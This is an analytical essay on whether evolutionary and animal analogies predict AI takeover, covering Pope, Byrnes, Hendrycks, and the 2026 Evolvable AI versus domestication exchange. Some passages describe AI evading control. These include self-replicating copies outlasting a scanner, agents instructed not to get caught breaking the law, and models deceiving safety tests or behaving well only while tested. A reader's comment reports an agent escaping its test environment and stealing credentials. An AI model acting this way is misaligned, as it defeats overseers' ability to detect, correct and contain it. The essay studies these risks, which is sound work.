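Chimpanzees are the usual example. There are at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees and more than eight billion people, and the chimpanzees' survival depends largely on what people do with their forests. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls our situation with AI "the gorilla problem". Bostrom argues that chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched humanity off because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system could do the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but very far from airtight.

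One gap in the premises is what the AI wants. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, adds the condition that AI systems don't want to obey us. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 about two species that want something only one can have. Without a premise like these, the argument shows at most that AI could take control if it tried.

The second premise is also open to doubt. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and that a calculator is better than anyone at sums. A defender can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above a certain level, which only humans have reached. This is possible, but then the evidence for a link between intelligence and dominance comes from one species. Humans also store and pass on more knowledge than any other species, which could explain their dominance instead.

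### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) accepts that human capability rose very suddenly by evolutionary standards, but argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI training. Berglund's *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (2020) had already traced the rise to a shift from biological to cultural evolution.

In Pope's account, non-human animals learn throughout their lives, but everything they have learned disappears when they die. The next generation inherits only genes, which natural selection changes slightly according to which animals had more offspring. Humans reduced this loss when they began to pass on part of their knowledge through culture.

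To show how much this mattered, Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. In the time natural selection takes to make one adjustment to the genes, a single brain makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion.

Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances over 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this view, brains had been improving gradually for a long time, but this made little difference while each generation had to start learning from scratch. Human capability then rose suddenly when culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned.

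The last step of the argument is that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting model, rather than running billions of training steps, deleting the result and keeping only one small change to the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final run. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the previous one that reusing the earlier work would save comparatively little.

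Human brains changed little while human abilities spread, so Pope credits the spread to a growing stock of knowledge that each generation could learn from. He concludes that the range of tasks an AI system can do should likewise grow as its training data cover more fields, without a sudden jump to generality. He still thinks AI could improve quickly by doing AI research or by collecting its own data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one humans got from culture.

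The figure of 100,000 depends heavily on guesses. One is that an adjustment in one brain is worth about as much as a generation of natural selection. And if culture preserved only a billionth of what people learn, it would be barely faster than genetic evolution. But the broader claim doesn't depend on an exact figure. People went from starting to farm to landing on the moon in about 12,000 years, far too short a time for natural selection to have adapted them to rocket engineering.

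### What animals pass on, and what models forget

Less of what other animals learn is lost at death than Pope supposes. Bumblebees can learn from one another a behaviour that a lone bee couldn't work out, according to *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). The same paper describes a young Japanese macaque called Imo, who began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade, macaques were washing them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour, and by the 1980s some were digging pools out of sight of thieves. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025). Bighorn sheep that people had moved to new land didn't migrate at first, but over several generations they became better at following the fresh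 grass uphill in spring.

Cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last until it has skills that nobody could have invented alone, seems to be rare. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) describes the evidence for it in other animals as limited and contested. Pope could therefore say that animals accumulate very little, and most of his argument would still hold. But if many species could already pass on some of their learning, that ability wasn't enough to start a civilisation. Something else must have changed in humans, such as language, the size of their groups or their judgement about what to copy. Nobody knows which of these mattered most, so we can't be sure that AI systems already have it.

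Byrnes thinks Pope's account leaves out judgement, since it explains how people transmit ideas but not how they tell good ones from bad. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them any new data. An AI system with equally good judgement in every field could extend its range without all the new training data that Pope expects it to need.

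When Byrnes wrote this in January 2025, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI systems have since settled many, but a computer can check a mathematical proof. Byrnes was concerned with subjects such as law, military strategy and philosophy, where no such check exists, so the mathematical results don't show how well AI can judge its own ideas there.

AI may also have a bottleneck. A language model can learn something new during a conversation, but its parameters normally stay the same, so it starts the next conversation without that knowledge. If a copy of a model in a vaccine laboratory discovers that the incubator runs warm, the next copy will have to discover it again unless someone saves the discovery or trains the model on it, much as a young animal has to learn for itself what its parents knew. If developers found a reliable way to keep everything useful that millions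 of copies learn, capability might jump. The size of the jump would depend on how much of that learning was new, and nobody has a good estimate.

In the comments on Pope's essay, a reader asked whether models that reason at length before answering had made AI training more like evolution. Another reader pointed out that developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't encode what an animal has seen in its offspring's genes. This difference makes the bottleneck easier to remove in AI, but it doesn't show that developers have removed it.

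### How much one history can prove

Pope illustrates his conclusion with a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He thinks other carmakers would learn nothing from the explosions, because they would never do this. Zvi's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) argues that it would be useful to know that a leading carmaker had been so reckless. Zvi also thinks that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble people working out how to teach other people, the process that Pope credits with humanity's rise.

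Zvi's main argument is that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, we would find this reassuring about AI. The actual history should therefore make us more worried.

Bayes' rule shows what they disagree about. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems have a general tendency to make sudden leaps in capability, and let E be the sudden rise of humans. Then

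P(G|E) / P(not G|E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E|G) / P(E|not G)].

As Pope describes Soares's position, the human rise was almost certain if G is true and very unlikely otherwise, so the last fraction is huge. Pope replies that removing the bottleneck would have caused the rise whether or not G is true, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gives G a 20% chance, and thinks the human rise was half as likely without G as with it, should raise that chance to 33%. Nobody understands how human culture began well enough to justify a fraction of exactly 1 or a very large one. Human history is therefore probably weak evidence for sudden leaps in AI.

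### Byrnes's comparison with a human lifetime

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model for AI development, and proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021).

| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that developers write |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |

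Byrnes expects engineers to design AI's learning methods themselves instead of finding them through an automated search like evolution, because the methods follow fairly simple principles that people can work out, and testing millions of them automatically would be extremely expensive. People developed flying machines in a similar way, by studying birds and the air rather than breeding generations of machines to see which flew best.

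Comparing AI with a person learning over a lifetime gives some support to both sides of the argument about whether a capable system can take on any task. The same newborn brain could learn farming, surgery or rocket engineering, although natural selection never prepared it for the last two. But each takes years of practice and teaching, and nobody masters them all. Similarly, an AI that could learn any field might still have to learn each one separately.

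Byrnes illustrates what can happen after training with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted humans to pass on their genes, so she gave them a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, and checked that the design worked in Africa at the time. She then left them alone until 2025, when she was surprised to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Ev stands for AI developers, who might be just as surprised if they left AI systems to make discoveries and inventions on their own.

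Ev never changed her design, so everything that surprised her came from what people had learned and built. Byrnes thinks she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, and so rejects the idea that the human rise was a one-off gain from learning that had previously gone to waste. In the story, however, nobody was watching, whereas developers can look at what a system has done after an hour and then correct it or switch it off. Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference, though he doubts that tests before release could predict how a system would behave once it had ideas its testers never considered.

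It is unclear whether Ev should be disappointed, because most countries now have too few births to replace their populations, but there are far more humans than there were 100,000 years ago. Pope objects to treating modern people as an old system in a new environment. Each child learns from birth in the modern world, so a modern adult is more like the result of a new training run. If so, the difference between ancient and modern desires reveals little about how one trained AI would behave in unfamiliar situations.

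### Individual intelligence or culture

Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago. Since then, human power over other species has grown enormously, while human brains have changed little. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* attributes human dominance to the ability to create and pass on useful knowledge, tools and institutions, rather than to individual intelligence.

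Lost explorers show how little people can do without the right knowledge. In 1854 the American naval officer Isaac Strain led a well-supplied expedition into the Darién forest in Panama. The men were motivated and cooperated well, but they failed to make fishhooks or canoes, or to work out which fruits and seeds were safe to eat. The Cuna people had prospered in the same forest for centuries or longer, and so had howler and spider monkeys.

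An experiment with young children also suggests that humans start with a particular advantage in learning from others. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) describes how Herrmann and colleagues gave a range of tests to chimpanzees, orang-utans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems with physical objects, but the children did much better on social ones. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them.

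Culture and individual intelligence may also have developed together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the theory that animals with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone, although two species could differ for many other reasons. If the theory is right, it makes little sense to ask whether brains or culture made humans dominant, because the two worked together.

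In laboratory studies, people have passed designs for paper aeroplanes and baskets along chains of participants. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) reports that the designs are more likely to improve when people can teach or talk to each other, and when the groups are larger or only partly connected. The designs can improve without participants understanding why they work, as long as participants copy the successful ones.

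If individual intelligence explains most of human dominance, one AI system that was clearly smarter than any person might be enough to put us in the chimpanzees' position. If culture explains most of it, the danger comes more from what a large population of AI systems could learn and share. A person needs about 20 years to grow up and learn a profession, while a company can copy a trained model in minutes. If 1,000 copies each spent a day on a different problem, and developers could combine all the lessons, every copy would start the next day with almost three years of experience. AI systems can also start with the whole internet, whereas early humans, as Byrnes points out, had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing.

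Combining the lessons may be difficult, since training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Copies that share everything might also all adopt the same mistake, which may be why partly connected groups do well in the experiments.

Culture also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, because chimpanzees can't read our books, but people can often use what AI discovers. For example, researchers soon simplified the AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As long as people can use AI discoveries, those discoveries will add to human knowledge too. This could stop if AI systems shared their discoveries in a form people couldn't read, or much faster than people could check them.

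### Threshold, speed and outcome

The human case proves that a learning system can become capable of tasks far beyond those that shaped it, at least when many such systems share what they learn. But humans are a single case, and the process that produced them is very different from the one that produces AI systems.

We can't tell from the human case where the threshold lies. The number of neurons alone doesn't determine general intelligence, because an African elephant has about 250 billion, compared with about 86 billion in a human and 28 billion in a chimpanzee. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in their language, hands, childhood and social groups, and with only one success to study, we can't tell which of these differences were necessary. Nor can we infer that general intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved, no matter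 how many other planets it failed to appear on.

The speed of AI progress is just as uncertain, because we can't tell from human history what in AI development corresponds to a human generation. The 12,000 years between the first farms and the moon landing are about 600 generations of 20 years each. If one generation corresponds to one new AI model, and a company releases ten models a year, the same progress would take 60 years. If it corresponds to a daily round in which copies of a model share what they have learned, it would take less than two years.

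AI developers design their systems, choose the training data and can cut off the electricity, whereas chimpanzees had no comparable control over humans. How long developers keep this control depends on how much independence and access they give AI.

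## Comparing AI with evolving organisms and rival species

Some people predict what AI will do by pointing to human power over chimpanzees. Others liken AI to a virus, an invasive species, a lion cub or a domestic dog. Some of these comparisons suggest that AI will take over and others suggest that it won't, so they can't all be good guides.

One can test a comparison between AI and organisms or species by identifying the mechanism that produced the result in biology and checking whether AI has it. It also helps to look for equally close comparisons that support the opposite conclusion, and to ask what the comparison adds to direct study of the AI system.

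One could argue that AI will become resistant to human control as bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics. Resistance spreads because bacteria vary, pass on their differences and multiply on their own while the drug kills the bacteria without resistance. A program that copied itself with small changes would share this mechanism, so the comparison would be a reason to expect resistance. A chatbot that its maker replaces every few months doesn't copy itself, so the comparison offers only an image of something hard to kill. A comparison with smallpox points the other way, because smallpox also multiplied and varied, but people eradicated it. A company could learn more by testing whether its program can copy itself than by comparing it with bacteria.

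### Selection among competing AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if many developers want the opposite. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and a gene that made lions care for every cub would soon disappear.

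The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome. AI systems also differ from one another, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

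Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they should make more money and other companies should copy them. Suppose that 1% of agents have the weaker rule, and that each leaves 1.1 successors for every one that a stricter agent leaves. If copying is perfect, the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis of the argument, gives the change in one generation as

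Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 for an agent with the weaker rule and 0 for any other, w is its number of successors, and a bar means an average. The covariance is 0.00099 and the average number of successors is 1.001, so the share of agents with the weaker rule rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The share passes half after 49 generations, which would take 49 years at one generation a year but less than a year at one a week. This is why Hendrycks expects AI to evolve much faster than animals.

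The same equation can give the opposite result. If fines and lost customers meant that each agent with the weaker rule left only 0.9 successors, fewer than one agent in 15,000 would have that rule after 49 generations. Lewontin's conditions would hold in both cases. They guarantee that something will spread, but what gets an agent copied determines whether that is lawbreaking or obedience.

### Breeders and ecosystems

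Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, a team of two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, developed the argument further in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. The paper distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and whatever is good at spreading becomes common.

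Tierra, a program the biologist Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, shows what can happen in an ecosystem. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, small self-copying programs competed in Tierra for memory and processor time, and nobody set them a goal. Parasites appeared that left out the resource-intensive instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Their hosts became resistant, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. This is much better evidence than a resemblance to animals, because the mechanism operated in software. But the programs stayed in a world Ray had built, where only copying mattered.

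Müller and colleagues also think that attempts to control evolving AI would favour the systems best at escaping control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* presents this as a general rule that holds unless control is perfect, and gives pesticides and antibiotics as examples.

Suppose a million copies of a self-replicating program are running on the internet, and ten of them can usually hide from a scanner. Every day the scanner deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, and then each survivor becomes ten. The number of ordinary copies therefore falls by 90% each day, while the number of hidden ones grows fivefold. After three days only about 2,250 copies are left, and the defenders may think they have won. After eight days there are almost four million, and nearly all of them can hide.

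However, control can work without being perfect. If the defenders improve the scanner on the third day so that it deletes 95% of the hidden copies, the number of these copies will halve every day and they will soon die out, unless a new variant can evade the improved scanner too. The outcome depends on whether the defenders can delete copies faster than the copies multiply, and on how quickly they can respond to new variants.

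The biologists' other reason for expecting escape applies even when people do the breeding. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive them or get around their restrictions, whereas farmers breed cows for milk, and giving more milk doesn't help a cow open gates.

Evolution could also be faster in AI than in animals, because a developer can copy what one model has learned into the next. An AI system might borrow useful code from elsewhere or design its own improvements, whereas an animal population has to wait for a lucky mutation.

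### Harm without general ability

*Evolvable AI* argues that AI could be dangerous long before it can do everything people can, and it gives two examples from biology. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the planet uninhabitable for the organisms already living there. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots could do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

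But these examples don't support capability generalisation. Rabies is good at manipulating mammals because its ancestors adapted to them over a very long time, and it can't use that ability for anything else.

An organism can also do harm without taking control, as rabies does when it kills people. Self-copying AI might do harm more as the cyanobacteria did, by using up electricity and computing power that people need. To threaten humanity's future this way, the AI would have to keep spreading after people noticed the shortage and started switching machines off.

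### The case that AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reject Hendrycks's argument because it uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more successors, including dog breeding. But only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfish creatures. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from mating. Boudry and Friederich think AI is similar because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

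They define domestication as human control over reproduction, so domestication is a matter of degree. The table applies their criterion to several populations, including the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results.

| Population | What determines which members reproduce | Do the copies vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | Breeders' choices | Yes |
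| House cats | Mostly the cats' own choices | Yes |
| Programs in Tierra | Competition for memory and processor time | Yes |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Mainly scores on coding tests that people chose | Yes |
| Most computer viruses | Which computers they can infect | Hardly at all |

*Evolvable AI* presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because the machine's agents reproduce by doing well on tests that people set. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) describes how self-improving agents tend to improve for a while and then stop, at a level that depends on how good the system is and how well its test measures improvement. Once the test can't distinguish a better version from a worse one, selection can't improve the agents further. In an ecosystem the test is survival,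 which keeps separating variants for as long as they compete.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people doesn't favour selfishness unless people want it or fail to notice it. They don't claim that this makes domesticated AI safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. But competition can improve safety. Aircraft became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about crashes and regulators investigated them. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works.

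### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI* had already responded to the domestication argument by arguing that no single breeder is in charge, because anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose parameters are public. A company might select for docility, while websites select for whatever holds people's attention and criminals select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that most crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people with different tastes, not from one central programme. Many breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that they will all become selfish. Variety is less reassuring if most breeders favour the same trait. For example, an AI that is good at getting past filters would suit spammers, fraudsters and impatient office workers.

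Boudry answers the objection about cognitive ability by saying that people have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can improve indefinitely without learning anything about the people who test it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such a program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to build systems that have one. The objection is about those systems, so chess computers are a poor guide to them.

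In July, the journal published a shorter version of Boudry's argument with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over ten million tasks in ordinary use, the same model would cause about 100 disasters.

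Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, acknowledges this risk but points out that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they knew nothing about genes and kept the animals they liked. Breeding did sometimes go wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. The comparison of methods is fair, but a poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, and farmers can stop planting it, while a similar fault in a widely used model could affect millions of people before anyone traced it.

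They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive, and that this gives them influence over people. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they continue a story as human writers would. In biology, a deceiver's genes spread if the trick works, but a model in use gains nothing of that kind. This difference matters for whether natural selection is the cause, but it matters less to someone choosing between models, because a false answer on a safety test can lead the company to keep the wrong one, whether or not the model wanted anything. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which a dog can't do.

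Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a sound objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation, but if selfish goals arose by accident in training, deception could still keep developers from selecting against them.

### Reproduction without supervision

Both sides accept that AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues want to require human approval before any AI system deploys a copy of itself, and to keep records of which models descend from which. The two sides disagree about how close this danger is and how bad it would be.

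As evidence that it is close, the reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they reached new computers by exploiting security flaws. Yet *Evolvable AI* acknowledged in April that known agents couldn't fully replicate themselves and that people still maintained the machines they ran on. Both can be true, because a program can copy its files to another computer and still have no means of paying for electricity or replacing a broken chip. Natural selection could improve such a program only if its copies had heritable differences, though a program that made identical copies could still do harm without evolving.

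In a comment, a reader of Boudry's second essay says the boundary has already been crossed. The reader describes an agent running on OpenAI models that escaped from its test environment, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, stole credentials and moved between public services over a weekend. This would be a serious failure of control, and it shows some of the skills a feral system would need. But the agent's copies would be a feral population only if they kept reproducing and competing after the task was over.

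It would help to agree on how to tell when a system is close to reproducing by itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but will be hard to regulate without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. With this kind of direct study, regulators could measure how often an agent manages to copy itself, whether the copies differ and whether people can delete them all, instead of deciding which organism it most resembles.

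Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI that has no final winner, like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. He also says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is because a parasite usually needs living hosts to spread. AI systems would need people in the same way while people ran the power stations and chip factories, but not if machines could do that work. Cyanobacteria didn't depend on the microbes they poisoned, so they had no such limit. Boudry mentions an exception, which is that humans helped drive several large animals to extinction. He argues that feral AI would be in a different position because obedient AI systems would help people fight it. That depends on the obedient systems being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and staying obedient.

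Boudry and Friederich suggest that feral AI might not evolve blindly either, because intelligent systems would plan their own improvements instead of leaving them to natural selection. This weakens the prediction that they would become selfish like animals, but they could still be dangerous because their plans might conflict with ours.

### Toads, dogs and the choice of animal

TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* conveyed the biologists' warning with a vivid comparison. Cane toads are a familiar example. People released about a hundred of them in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane, and Australia is now thought to have some 200 million. The toads bred quickly without needing human approval, ate almost anything and poisoned the predators that tried to eat them.

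AI is also spreading quickly, but mostly because people want it. Companies buy the chips, pay for the electricity and can close the account of a customer who misuses a model. A self-copying agent that finds its own computers would share a mechanism with an invasive species, but a popular product resembles one only superficially. The comparison is also selective, because most species that people carry to new places never become pests, and any risk estimate based on invasive species would have to count those too.

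The comparison with dogs is closer to today's AI, because people decide which models to keep. It is a weaker guide to what would happen if that control ended. A commenter on Boudry's first essay points out that feral dogs aren't wolves. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. Escaped AI might likewise keep much of its trained behaviour, depending on whether that behaviour helped or hindered the AI's spread and on how many generations had passed.

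Critics of such comparisons observe that people often choose the animal to fit the conclusion. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might compare training it to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but may attack its keeper as an adult. A golden retriever puppy is just as charming and grows up to be harmless, and nothing we know about language models makes them more like the chimpanzee than the retriever. If swapping the animal reverses the conclusion while the facts about AI stay the same, the comparison was not evidence for that conclusion. It can still show that something is possible. The chimpanzee shows that good behaviour early on doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, but not how likely that change is in AI.

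Some biologists have suggested comparing people and AI to organisms that merged, rather than to rival species. The mitochondria in our cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they now reproduce only as part of a larger organism. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them as a unit. For that to happen, combinations of people and AI would have to succeed or fail together and pass on whatever made them successful, so heavy use of AI wouldn't be enough. At present, children don't inherit their family's chatbot, and a company can sell the same model to competing firms.

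### Horns, brains and beaks

Reassuring comparisons need the same scrutiny. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Our ancestors competed for status, and those who won had more children, so humans came to associate cleverness with dominance. Because AI hasn't been through natural selection, they expect it to have no such drive. They add that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but have no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males, who are no cleverer, fight for mates.

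This comparison identifies a mechanism and observes that AI lacks it, which most such comparisons don't do. It is a good reply to anyone who infers a desire for power from intelligence alone. But it rules out only one possible cause of power-seeking. An AI system might also seek power because power helps with some other goal, or because it imitates the ambition in the human writing it was trained on. And harm doesn't require a desire for dominance. People have done elephants enormous harm to get farmland and ivory, without any wish to rank above them in a hierarchy.

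In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) asks whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species, which has invented several ways to destroy itself. Mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. The survivors of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small animals that could eat many things and sheltered in burrows or water.

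The horseshoe crabs are weak evidence, because the only species with human-like general intelligence is so young. Any lineage that has lasted hundreds of millions of years was bound to lack it, however useful it is. Klotz accepts that it is too early to judge. Large brains do have disadvantages, but these arise through pregnancy and childhood, which AI models don't have. Birds with relatively large brains are also less likely to die in a given year, so the evidence on brains is mixed.

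A short future for intelligent species also wouldn't make takeover less likely. Horseshoe crabs have lasted a very long time without controlling anything, and an AI system could take control and then destroy itself along with us. Klotz concludes that caution is needed, because even a well-aligned general intelligence might create dangers it couldn't predict.

Ecology also seems to suggest that generalists lose to specialists. A bird with a thick beak cracks hard seeds well but is clumsy with small ones, and a bird with a medium beak may do neither job as well as a specialist. On this view, an AI system meant to do everything will lose to systems that each do one thing.

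Whether generalists lose to specialists in nature depends on how stable their surroundings are. An insect that eats only one plant and doubles in number every year would multiply about 1,000 times in ten good years, while one that eats several plants and increases by half each year would multiply about 58 times. If the specialist's plant then failed for a single year, the specialist would die out and the generalist would survive. Klotz reports that animals that could eat many foods did better in mass extinctions, and that sabre-toothed cats died out when their large prey became scarce.

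The trade-off comes from having one body. A bird can't change its beak between meals, while an AI system can use a different program for each job or assign a copy of itself to each. Skills can still compete inside one model, but the training experiments measured that directly. They found gains as well as losses, and animal anatomy gave no way to predict which would occur.
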